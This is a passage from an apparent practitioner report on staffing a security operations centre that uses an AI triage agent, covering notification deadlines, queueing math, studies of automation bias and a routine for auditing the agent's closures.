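| DORA and its Delegated Regulation 2025/301 (EU) | Financial firms | First notification within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification |
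| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Disclosure within four business days of determining that an incident is material |
| Computer-security incident notification rule (US) | Banks | Notice to the regulator within 36 hours of determining that a notifiable incident has occurred |

These deadlines are no guide to how quickly an analyst should answer an alert. A bank could notify its regulator 30 hours after determining that an attack was notifiable and comply with the US rule, even if the attacker had stolen the data in the first 72 minutes. Answering the alert quickly doesn't guarantee a punctual report either, because someone still has to judge whether the incident is significant, major or material. Lawyers and managers usually make that judgment, so they need their own place in the contact list.

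The agent can make it unclear when the EU deadlines that run from awareness start. If it identifies an attack at 02:08 and nobody reads the verdict until 09:00, the organisation and its regulator could disagree about when the organisation became aware. Neither EU text expressly settles whether an unread verdict from software counts as awareness. The system should log both times, and the organisation's lawyers should decide before an incident which one it will use.

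## Staffing the queue so that the target is met

A SOC can meet an escalation target only if an analyst is free soon after an alert arrives. In the running example, the agent escalates 200 alerts a day, which makes about 67 hours of work if each takes 20 minutes. Three analysts on duty around the clock supply 72 hours, but most alerts would still wait longer than ten minutes for one of them.

### Why waits grow so sharply

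Three analysts can handle 216 alerts a day, 16 more than arrive. But alerts arrive at uneven intervals, and some take much longer than others. Analysts can't use idle time from a quiet half-hour to handle alerts that arrive in the next, busy one. If 16 alerts pile up, the three analysts need about a day to catch up. Four analysts can handle 288 alerts a day and would catch up in under four and a half hours.

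The table shows the average wait for three analysts at different volumes.

| Alerts a day | Share of time analysts are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69% | 11 minutes |
| 180 | 83% | 28 minutes |
| 200 | 93% | 78 minutes |
| 210 | 97% | 3 hours 48 minutes |

The last step adds only 5% to the volume but nearly triples the wait, because spare capacity falls from 16 alerts a day to 6.

### The Erlang C formula

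These waits come from a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It uses four quantities:

- λ is the average number of alerts that arrive per minute.
- τ is the average time an analyst spends on an alert, in minutes.
- *n* is the number of analysts on duty.
- *t* is the longest acceptable wait, in minutes.

The workload, *u* = λτ, is the average number of analysts that the alerts keep busy. Here it is (200 / 1,440) × 20 = 2.78. If *n* is not greater than *u*, the queue grows without limit. Otherwise, the probability *P* that an alert has to wait at all is

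*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

*X* = (*u*ⁿ / *n*!) × *n* / (*n* − *u*)

*S* = 1 + *u* + *u*²/2! + … + *u*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. *X* represents the situations in which every analyst is busy, and *S* those in which at least one is free. The share of alerts that wait longer than *t* is

*P* × e^(−(*n* − *u*)*t*/τ)

where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the target is to start work within ten minutes of escalation. With four analysts, *X* is 8.12 and *S* is 11.21, so *P* is 8.12 / 19.33, or 42%. The second factor is e^(−1.22 × 10/20), or 0.54. The product, 23%, is the share of alerts on which work starts late.

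### Putting critical alerts first

Ten of the 200 alerts are critical. If an analyst who becomes free always takes a critical alert first, such an alert waits only for someone to finish and for any critical alerts ahead of it. The share that starts late is then

*P* × e^(−(*n* − *u*₁)*t*/τ)

where *u*₁ is the workload from critical alerts alone, here 0.14.

| Analysts on duty | Time busy with alerts | Average wait, first come first served | Late, first come first served | Critical alerts late if they go first |
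|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 78 minutes | 77% | 21% |
| 4 | 69% | 7 minutes | 23% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 1.7 minutes | 6% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 46% | 0.5 minutes | 1.5% | 0.4% |

To start 95% of critical alerts on time, the SOC needs six analysts without the priority rule and five with it. The rule delays the other 190 alerts only slightly. With four analysts, for example, their average wait rises from 6.9 to 7.1 minutes.

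A ten-minute wait is rather long for the 15-minute decision target set earlier, because the agent may already have used three minutes. Limiting the wait to seven minutes would leave five minutes for the decision. With that limit, four analysts would start late on 11% of critical alerts and five analysts on 3.4%, so five would still be enough.

Phoning an analyst to interrupt work on an ordinary alert works better still. A critical alert then waits only when every analyst is already handling another critical one. With three analysts, that would happen to about one critical alert in 2,500. On this model, a SOC that allows interruptions could meet its target for critical alerts with three people on duty. The reason to add a fourth and fifth would be to shorten the wait for ordinary alerts, which would otherwise average more than an hour. Those alerts may include a real attack that the agent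 has rated too low.

### From posts to people

A post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. Suppose a full-time analyst is contracted for 2,080 hours and spends 320 of them on leave, public holidays, illness and training. That leaves 1,760 hours, so each post needs about five people, and three to six posts need about 15 to 30. On this basis, the Illinois centre's team of nine would fill fewer than two posts.

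With five posts, alerts occupy the analysts only 56% of the time. The rest need not be wasted, because analysts can spend it on work they can drop as soon as an alert arrives, such as reviewing a sample of the agent's closures.

Larger teams need proportionally less slack. If a SOC had ten times as many alerts and 35 analysts on duty, the analysts would be busy 79% of the time and still start late on fewer than 1% of alerts. This is one advantage of sharing a monitoring service with other organisations, provided they don't all come under attack at once.

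### Bursts, busy hours and hard cases

The formula treats alerts as unrelated events that arrive at a steady average rate. Both assumptions can fail during an attack, and both failed when the Illinois database server raised 1,101 alerts in three and a half hours.

Suppose 30 extra alerts arrive at once while every analyst is busy. Five analysts finish 15 alerts an hour, so the last of the 30 waits about two hours. Because ordinary alerts keep arriving, the team needs four and a half hours to clear the backlog. Four analysts would need about eight hours, and three would need 45. An agent that groups related alerts into one case can prevent much of this delay, as long as the alerts it groups belong to the same attack.

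Alert volume also varies with the time of day. Chen, Duncklee and colleagues (*PCAM*, 2022) studied 44 days of alerts at Dartmouth College. On weekdays, the alerts that the college's analysts considered real came mostly between noon and three in the afternoon. At weekends, they also peaked in the evening and between three and four in the morning.

If 130 of the 200 escalations in the running example arrived in the 12 daytime hours, five analysts on duty at all hours would start late on 21% of the daytime alerts. Six analysts by day and four by night would work the same total hours and start late on 6% of the alerts in each period.

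Chen and colleagues also scheduled analysts' breaks around the expected peaks. They counted an alert as uncovered if the team had no capacity for it in the ten-minute period when it arrived. Their schedule brought the expected number of uncovered alerts close to zero and cost about a third less in pay than one that simply maximised hours worked. When they replayed six further days of real alerts, none went uncovered.

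But in simulations with fluctuating arrivals, the same approach left 72% of real alerts uncovered by day and 77% by night. A version that allowed for fluctuations left 34% uncovered by day and 42% by night. The simulated fluctuations also raised the number of real alerts in a day shift from 279 to about 502, so the test was harsher than ordinary variation. It still shows that a schedule built on averages may give little protection on a bad day.

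The third weak assumption concerns handling times. With an average handling time of 20 minutes, the Erlang C model implies that about one alert in 20 takes more than an hour and hardly any takes a whole shift, but handling a real attack can easily take that long. If one case occupies one of the five analysts for the rest of the shift, only four are left for the queue, and the share of late alerts rises from 6% towards 23%. A SOC is therefore most likely to be short of analysts while it is dealing with an attack.

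Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, found both bursts and very long handling times in records of software flaws waiting for repair. They divided the records into periods with a fairly stable pattern and simulated a queue for each, using the recorded arrival and repair times, to estimate the number of people at work with a reported accuracy of 91 to 96%. Repairs are much slower than alert triage, but a SOC can use the same approach. It can replay a year of its own escalations, including the worst days, to see how many would start late with four, five or six analysts. The replay is a better basis for the budget than the formula, which gives a first estimate.

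### When the agent removes the easy alerts

A better agent sends people fewer alerts, but those that remain take longer. For example, *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports, based on figures from SOC staff, that Tier 1 analysts spend about ten minutes on an alert that needs manual work and Tier 2 analysts spend up to two hours. The paper's cost estimate assumes that Tier 1 resolves half of these alerts and that the other half take a further two hours on average.

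On those assumptions, 100 alerts take 7,000 minutes. An agent that resolved all 50 of the easier ones would leave 50 that take 130 minutes each, or 6,500 minutes in total. This would halve the number of alerts but reduce the work by only 7%.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose an improved agent stops escalating 80 alerts that took analysts five minutes each. Escalations fall by 40%, from 200 to 120, but the work falls by only 10%, from 4,000 minutes to 3,600. The average escalated alert now takes 30 minutes instead of 20.

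| Analysts on duty | Late with 200 alerts at 20 minutes | Late with 120 alerts at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 59% |
| 4 | 23% | 19% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 5.7% |

A manager who cut the posts from five to three because escalations had fallen by 40% would make 59% of the remaining alerts late. The SOC should therefore base its staffing plans on the measured handling time of the alerts that still reach people, and measure it again after every change to the agent's authority.

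### Planning for 80% of analysts' effort

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes how a US defence operations centre plans its capacity. The centre expects analysts to spend 80% of a shift on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing detection signatures. At that level of effort, the team can inspect 1,920 alerts an hour, and an average of 1,919 arrive.

A margin of one alert an hour would be reckless without other reserves. Analysts can postpone the other 20% of their work, such as writing signatures, and at full effort they could inspect about 2,400 alerts an hour. When a backlog forms, managers first use this time, then help with the alerts themselves, and finally bring in on-call analysts. This works only if the 20% is normally free for other tasks. If the queue takes up that time every day, the centre loses its first reserve and analysts have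 no time to write signatures.

The centre judges its operational effectiveness by the average total time per alert, including waiting and investigation. For each hour, it averages the times of the alerts that analysts investigated in that hour. An average of one hour or less is ideal, up to four hours is acceptable, and anything longer is unacceptable. The measure gives managers an early sign that the whole queue is slowing down, but averages are too coarse for critical alerts.

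The 80% rule doesn't transfer directly to a small SOC either. In the running example, dividing the workload of 2.78 analysts by 0.8 gives about 3.5 analysts on duty, which is too few to meet a ten-minute target. The defence centre, by contrast, makes quick first inspections, at a rate that implies about 15 seconds each, and can tolerate average times of an hour or more.

#### Reserves and deliberate floods

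Shah and colleagues used simulations to test whether an attacker could exhaust the reserves by setting off extra alerts. The defender could make 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks, equal to about 15 hours of normal work, and a learning program decided when to use them. The average time stayed acceptable when the attacker could send at most 28,800 extra alerts. When the attacker could send 10% more than that, with a daily limit, the average time exceeded four hours in 22% of all hours.

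The attacker also succeeded without raising the volume of alerts. The defender could add inspections only in blocks of 60, so the attacker sent alerts in multiples of 30, which made the defender add more inspections than it needed until the reserve ran out. Retraining the defender's program on this tactic removed the weakness, and the retrained version let the queue grow somewhat longer before adding inspections. A simple rule that added one inspection for each alert over the backlog limit also resisted the tactic well.

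The experiment was a simulation, but it suggests that a SOC should release reserves in proportion to the excess backlog and hold some back for a second wave. On-call staff can help with long bursts but not with the ten-minute target, since an analyst who needs half an hour to get to a computer can't reach a waiting alert in time. In the running example, analysts might drop other work when three alerts are waiting and call in help when 15 are waiting, enough to occupy five people for an hour.

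### What better backlog management can achieve

Later research looked for ways to get more out of the same team. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia (2024), in *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management*, grouped similar alerts and assigned each group to analysts with suitable skills. According to the SOC they worked with, an alert took three minutes if the analyst had all the relevant skills and six if the analyst had none.

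In one eight-hour shift, 931 alerts needed at least 2,793 minutes of work, but the five analysts had only 2,400. Ghadermazi and colleagues calculated that skill matching would let the team handle 680 alerts, compared with 529 if analysts took turns. This would cut the backlog at the end of the shift from 402 to 251, about 38%. Over a simulated week, the backlog would fall from 4,757 to 1,871. The abstract reports a 60% reduction for a single shift, but the detailed results show a reduction of that size only for the week.

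Even with the improved method, the backlog grew every day. Better assignment can bring a slightly overloaded team back within its capacity, but no ordering of the queue helps for long if more work arrives than the team can do.

Their system also discarded 34–39% of incoming messages each day as redundant, for instance because analysts had investigated the same machine within the past two days. The two-day limit reduces the risk of missing a new attack but doesn't remove it, because a second criminal group may take over a machine soon after the first one breaks in. A safer version would attach the new alert to the earlier case and show it to the analyst who handled that case.

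### An economic model of language models in the SOC

In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) calculate when a language model saves a SOC more than it costs. They assume 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 reach analysts. Those take an average of 20 minutes each, so the workload is almost the same as in the running example.

In the basic case, the language model assists an analyst. A correct answer reduces the time for a task to a fraction η of what it was. An analyst always notices a wrong answer and redoes the task, which takes the full time plus a fraction β for the failed attempt. If *E* is the share of correct answers, the time needed compared with working unaided is

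*E*η + (1 − *E*)(1 + β)

Casoria and colleagues set η and β to 0.75. For their most accurate model, with *E* = 0.92, the result is 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83, a saving of 17%. The saving falls to zero at 75% accuracy, and below that the model increases the time analysts spend.

The saving also has to cover the one-off costs of setting up the system, changing procedures and training staff, spread over three years. In the basic case, adoption is reliably profitable only for accurate models bought as an online service, with one-off costs below 10% of the analysts' cost and little uncertainty about the inputs. Most of the financial benefit depends on removing human review. The limit on one-off costs rises to 20% if analysts recognise wrong answers immediately (β = 0), and to between 80 and 90% for the best models if correct answers need no analyst time (η = 0).

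Without that review, some wrong answers will go unnoticed. Casoria and colleagues estimate that one missed breach about every seven years, at an average US cost of $10.22 million, would cancel the gain from full automation, which implies a gain of roughly $1.5 million a year. If each missed attack costs $500,000, as assumed earlier, three misses a year would cancel that gain. With one real attack a day, the agent would have to miss fewer than about 0.8% of attacks to preserve any of the gain, and a SOC would need several hundred test attacks without a miss to show that the agent meets this limit.

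The estimates are uncertain. The accuracy figures come from mostly multiple-choice tests, many of which were run on AI models that are now obsolete. Several other inputs rest on the researchers' experience, and nobody has yet checked the model behind the estimates against a working SOC.

The model's omissions matter more for staffing decisions. It excludes containment and recovery work, as well as critical incidents, which go to a separate response team. It also assumes that analysts' roles stay the same and does not include a queue. The model includes about 69 hours of analyst work a day, whereas staffing five posts around the clock takes 120 paid hours. Because it leaves out critical incidents and waiting time, it cannot show how many people a SOC needs to answer critical alerts.

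### Can a SOC cut its first-tier staff?

A smaller team may be reasonable in some SOCs. If the 17% saving applied to the running example, and the 20-minute average did not already include the agent's help, the average alert would take 16.6 minutes. Four analysts would then start late on 2.5% of critical alerts instead of 6%, so the SOC could meet its 95% target with four posts instead of five and save about five salaries.

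The saving is uneven because posts come in whole numbers. A small improvement can make a post unnecessary if the team is already close to the target, while a larger improvement may change nothing. Each cut also does more damage than the one before, because a fourth analyst matters more than a fifth. The remaining team would recover more slowly from a burst of alerts and have fewer people to take back the agent's work if the agent lost its authority.

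An agent takes over mostly Tier 1 work, but the alerts it leaves often need Tier 2 skills. Removing junior posts therefore doesn't free the analysts who are in short supply. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, in *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* (2019), argue that the quality of analysis depends on the mix of expertise as well as on having enough people. Casoria and colleagues describe Tier 2 analysts as having three to five years of experience, so a SOC that stops hiring juniors will have to recruit Tier 2 analysts from organisations that still train them.

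Layoffs are also hard to reverse, and a SOC may not need them. Casoria and colleagues cite a SANS Institute survey in which 70% of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years. A SOC can therefore leave one vacancy open at a time and retrain some of the remaining juniors for harder cases. Before it cuts a post permanently, it should run for several months with one analyst fewer on each shift and still meet its target for critical alerts at night and at weekends. Those months should include at least one serious burst or a realistic exercise.

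## Keeping supervisors able to catch the agent's mistakes

A SOC can have enough analysts on duty and still miss its agent's mistakes. People who supervise software that is nearly always right start to accept its verdicts too readily, pay less attention to what it does and get out of practice at doing the work themselves. The danger is greatest when people are on the loop, because the agent carries on whether or not anyone is watching.

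### How supervision decays

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, summarises the two kinds of mistake that result, errors of commission and errors of omission. A supervisor makes the first by locking an innocent user's account because the agent recommended it, and the second by overlooking a compromised machine because the agent did not flag it.

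Complacency means watching a trusted system too little to notice when it fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after a period of correct operation. They linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of these problems and the loss of skill that accompanies them. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to do the rest and to monitor the automation. Operators then rarely practise, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the work is hardest. Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when little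 happened on the display. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews later experiments and finds complacency mainly where other tasks competed for people's attention. In one experiment, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they often overlooked the automation's failures. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them. A SOC therefore can't expect much from reminding analysts to stay alert, and has to change how they work.

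### What analysts do with an agent's verdict

Few studies have measured these effects in security work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there is little empirical research on how such signals affect analysts' decisions, and Malamas and Koutras make a similar complaint in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*. The best evidence is still Bono's phishing trial, which compared analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with analysts who worked without the agent. The table shows the share of emails each group classified correctly.

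| Agent's verdict | With the agent's verdict | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54% | 83% |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed more of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, but they were 21 percentage points more accurate on the harmless ones.

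The analysts had good reason to defer to the agent. Bono had told them, correctly, that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, and the trial awarded four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed more malicious emails, but on 20 cleared emails, one of them malicious, they would still earn an average of 18.5 points, compared with 15.7 for analysts who did not see the verdicts. Accurate information about the agent's reliability may therefore not be enough to keep analysts checking its closures.

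A similar pattern appears in daily work at the university SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, where six experienced analysts used the AI companion on 108 tickets. They lowered its verdict on eight of the 30 tickets it called malicious, reached a firm verdict on 28 of the 40 it called uncertain, and accepted all 38 it called benign. The paper cites the analysts' edits as a sign that they did not trust the companion blindly, which is fair for the first two groups. For the benign tickets, the companion may have been right every time, or the analysts may have stopped checking. The records don't show which, because nobody independently established the correct answers.

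How an agent explains its verdict also matters. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students triaged simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation shown with the recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
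| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence level, with written reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants read the written reasoning fastest, but beginners sometimes accepted it uncritically. The study is small, with 96 decisions for each kind of explanation, so the gap between the best and the worst is about 16 decisions. Rajhans, who works for Palo Alto Networks, does not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the results can't show which explanation best helps people catch an agent's mistakes.

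Practitioners worry about over-reliance. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. In almost all interviews, over-reliance received the highest rating of the five risks the researchers presented. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a language model's output, for reasons including time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager predicted that analysts would skip one review because it was easier, then another, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing the change.

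Some vendors present the same change as a benefit. Tim Leehealey, of the security platform Strike48, writes that analysts using AI agents "don't feel the need to second-guess what they're seeing". That is welcome when the agent is right, but second-guessing the agent is also how supervisors catch its mistakes.

### Evidence from aviation, medicine and the military

Most research on automation bias comes from other fields. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. It concludes that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

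In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The 38 harmful changes were about 7% of all assessments, but this understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the total includes cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when those changes occurred.

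*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar sequence with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public, who had to identify aircraft. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public.

These studies show that trained people sometimes drop a correct judgement because a machine disagrees, but their percentages don't apply to a SOC. A pathologist in an experiment gets wrong advice every few cases, whereas an analyst who reviews closed alerts may see hundreds of correct closures before a wrong one. A pilot may also feel the aircraft respond to a fault, but a wrongly closed alert gives the analyst no physical cue. Both differences suggest complacency could be worse in a SOC, although nobody appears to have measured it there.

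### Skill loss is still a forecast

One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues predicts that language models will erode analysts' skills, much as navigation software has eroded map reading, until a SOC can no longer function without the models. No published study appears to have tested the same SOC analysts' skills before and after a long period of working with an agent.

There are early signs of dependence. After less than four months with the companion, one analyst at the university SOC told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This shows a changed habit, but the analyst might have worked just as well without the tool. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt that they understood a subject but learned the least. If the same holds in a SOC, junior analysts have more to lose, because they may never acquire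 the skills that senior analysts already have.

Because measurements are lacking, a SOC has reason to collect its own. It can test how accurately its analysts work without help before deploying the agent, then repeat the test every few months.

### How little a random audit finds

Reviewing closed alerts is the obvious way to catch wrong closures. Suppose the agent in the running example wrongly closes one attack every ten days, a false-negative rate of 10%. On the day it happens, that closure is one of about 9,800. If analysts check 100 of the day's closures at random, the chance that the attack is among them is

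100 / 9,800 ≈ 1%

At this rate, the sample would include a missed attack about once every 980 days, or 2.7 years. In that time, the agent would have closed 98 attacks.

Finding no attacks among the checked closures is weak evidence that the agent is safe, as in a shadow trial. If the agent misses 10% of attacks and the SOC checks 100 closures a day for 90 days, there is a 91% chance of drawing none of the missed attacks. Even if the agent missed every attack, the chance would still be about 40%.

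Random checks are much better at finding common faults in the agent's work than rare ones. If the agent closes 5% of alerts without a record to support its verdict, a sample of 100 will contain about five such closures. If a log source fails and the share rises to 15%, the difference will probably be visible within a day or two. Auditors should therefore record whether the evidence justified each closure, as well as whether the alert came from an attack.

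#### Checking the doubtful closures more often

An audit finds more attacks if it concentrates on the closures most likely to be wrong. These include alerts with an unfamiliar combination of user, program and destination, and alerts the agent closed after making few searches or finding few records. They also include alerts where the agent changed its verdict without new evidence, since such changes were often for the worse in the ALERT-BENCH tests. Software outside the agent should select the sample, because an agent that misreads an attack may also report high confidence.

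Suppose these signs flag 300 of the 9,800 daily closures. Analysts check 80 of those and 20 of the remaining 9,500. If a share *f* of the missed attacks falls in the flagged group, the chance of drawing a given missed attack is

*f* × 80/300 + (1 − *f*) × 20/9,500

| Share of missed attacks in the flagged group | Chance with 100 random checks | Chance with weighted checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 13.4% |
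| 10% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The flagged group makes up 3% of closures, so the weighted sample does better whenever that group contains more than 3% of the missed attacks. It does worse if the group contains less than 3% of them, for instance if an attacker has learned to imitate routine activity. The 20 checks outside the group give the SOC some chance of discovering this.

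Weighted checks cost much less than random ones for each attack found. At five minutes per check and $75 an hour, based on the earlier price of $25 for 20 minutes, 100 checks a day cost about $228,000 a year. If analysts recognise 83% of the attacks in their sample, random checks cost about $740,000 per attack found, more than the $500,000 assumed for a missed attack. Weighted checks cost about $56,000 per attack found if half the missed attacks are in the flagged group. Even with weighted checks, the attacker may have done some of the damage before the audit.

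A weighted sample needs a correction to estimate the agent's error rate. Each closure checked in the flagged group represents 300/80 = 3.75 closures, and each one outside it represents 9,500/20 = 475. Suppose a week's 700 checks reveal 14 unsupported closures in the flagged group and one outside it. The estimated total is 14 × 3.75 + 475, or about 528 of the week's 68,600 closures (0.8%). Without the correction, the estimate would be 15 out of 700, or 2.1%. Most of the corrected total comes from the single finding outside the flagged group, so combining several weeks gives a more reliable estimate.

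#### Hiding the verdict from the auditor

An auditor who reviews a list of closed alerts knows that the agent called them all harmless, and may defer to the agent, as the analysts in Bono's trial did. The SOC can avoid this by removing the agent's verdicts and mixing the sampled closed alerts with escalated ones. Analysts then can't tell which alerts the agent closed, so they investigate them all the same way.

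### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

#### Deciding before seeing the agent's verdict

If analysts record their own verdict before seeing the agent's, they have to examine the evidence, and the SOC can see how often the agent changes their minds. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this kind of procedure reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, though. The pathologists and cadets also answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers.

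The system should show analysts the original logs and hide both the agent's verdict and its summary, because the agent selects facts for the summary that support its conclusion. In the running example, analysts could review 20 of the 200 escalated alerts this way each day, along with the sampled closures mixed in with them. Critical alerts should be exempt because the extra minutes matter too much.

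When an analyst changes a first verdict to match the agent's, someone should later check which verdict was right. An analyst who often abandons correct verdicts is showing automation bias, but if most changes correct a mistake, the agent is helping.

#### Planting test alerts

Real attacks are too rare to show whether analysts still recognise them, so the SOC has to simulate some. It can take recorded attack traffic, change the times and target addresses to fit its network, and replay the traffic into its sensors, as Kersten and colleagues did. Their ten simulated attacks produced 22 alerts without attacking any real machine.

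A planted alert that the agent correctly escalates tests only whether analysts agree with a correct decision. To find out whether they catch the agent's mistakes, the SOC also has to plant attacks with a wrong verdict, which it could do by swapping the verdicts on some of its planted alerts, as Bono did with emails. As with any staged attack, one person outside the shift has to know about the test.

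Five planted alerts a week give about 20 a month. If analysts recognise 16 of 20, their true recognition rate could be from 56 to 94%, so a SOC should judge the results over at least three months. It can also compare analysts' accuracy at the beginning and end of shifts. Ndichu and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy during a shift as one measure of alert fatigue.

Planted alerts measure how well SOC analysts catch mistakes, but no published study appears to have tested whether they also keep analysts attentive. Analysts who learn to recognise planted alerts may start dismissing odd alerts as tests. The planted alerts should therefore vary, and nobody should reveal that an alert was a test until the analyst has recorded a decision.

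#### Evidence that an analyst can reproduce

The companion at the university SOC at first presented its findings only as text. Analysts would not rely on the text even when it was correct, and in four weeks they used the companion on three of the tickets studied. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages behind each lookup, which the language model could not invent. Use rose considerably, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. The study had no control group and the researchers made other changes too, so the rise can't be attributed to the screenshots alone, but the analysts had asked for this kind of proof.

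Greater use doesn't necessarily mean better checking. A screenshot proves that the agent ran a lookup, but not that it chose the right one or drew the right conclusion. Every closure should include the exact searches, the period they covered, the number of records returned and a button to rerun them. Searches that returned nothing should be shown as prominently as those that found something.

Rejecting a closure should also take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so required extra work. In a SOC, an analyst who can confirm a closure with one click but has to fill in a form to reopen it has the same reason to let a wrong closure stand. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce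 over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it.

#### Working without the agent

Regular work without the agent is the most direct response to Bainbridge's concern about lost practice. Each analyst could spend two hours a week investigating ordinary alerts with only the usual logs and search tools. The alerts should come from a different class each week and include some that the agent normally closes, because analysts otherwise never practise on those.

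Nobody appears to have tested rotation in a SOC, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on experience with other skills. It may be easier to introduce than checks that mix human and automated work. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. A weekly session without the agent fits that preference better than having analysts decide first and compare their decisions with the agent's afterwards. Preferences don't show which arrangement catches more attacks, so a SOC shouldn't drop the other checks just because analysts dislike them.

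### Do the checks use up the time saved?

An obvious objection is that supervising the agent takes up the time the SOC bought it to save. In the running example, the checks would take about 13 hours a day.

| Check | Extra hours a day |
|---|---|
| 100 sampled closures at five minutes each | 8.3 |
| 20 escalated alerts on which analysts decide first, at five extra minutes each | 1.7 |
| Five planted alerts a week, with an hour to prepare and 20 minutes to handle each | 1.0 |
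| Two unaided hours a week for 25 analysts, working at two-thirds of their usual speed | 2.4 |

Suppose the team used to read 2,200 alerts a day at five minutes each, which took 183 hours. The 200 alerts the agent escalates take 67 hours, so it saves about 116 hours a day, and the checks take up a little over a tenth of the time saved. The five analysts on duty have a combined total of roughly 53 hours a day with no alert to handle, and they can do much of the checking then.

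In a smaller SOC, each random check covers a larger share of the agent's closures. If an agent closes 90 of 100 daily alerts, checking 15 of those closures at random gives a 17% chance of including a given wrong one. The checks take 75 minutes, which leaves most of the 7.5 hours the agent saves by closing the 90 alerts.

The objection is sound for some alert classes. If a class produces six alerts a day and analysts would have to check nearly all of the agent's closures to trust them, automating it saves almost no work. The SOC should leave that class to its analysts.

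### A weekly supervision routine

The following routine suits the SOC in the running example. A smaller one could keep the steps and reduce the numbers.

1. **Every day**, software outside the agent selects 80 flagged closures and 20 others, removes the verdicts and mixes them into the analysts' queue.
2. **Every day**, analysts record their own verdict on 20 escalated alerts before they see the agent's.
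3. **During the week**, a tester plants five attacks at varying times, including nights and weekends. At least two carry a wrong "harmless" verdict.
4. **During the week**, each analyst works for two hours without the agent.
5. **At the end of the week**, a senior analyst reruns the searches behind ten closures. The SOC manager and two analysts then spend an hour on the disagreements and the figures below, and assign someone to follow up each fault.

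The warning levels in the table are starting points, and a SOC should adjust them once it knows its own normal range.

| Number to watch | Warning level | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random closures with no supporting record | Twice the usual share | A log source has failed, or the agent has changed |
| Attacks found among closures | Any | The agent misjudges a type of attack, and similar closures need review |
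| Correct first verdicts that analysts changed to match the agent's | More than two a week | Automation bias |
| Agent verdicts that analysts overturn | Half the usual share | The agent has improved, or analysts have stopped checking |
| Alerts decided without opening any original log | More than 10% | Complacency, or too much work |
| Planted attacks recognised in the past three months | Below 80% | Analysts are missing attacks, especially if the wrong verdicts fooled them |
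| Accuracy in unaided work | Ten points below the same analyst's earlier results, over three months | Skill loss, or unusually hard cases |
| Planned checks completed | Below 90% | Other work is crowding out supervision |

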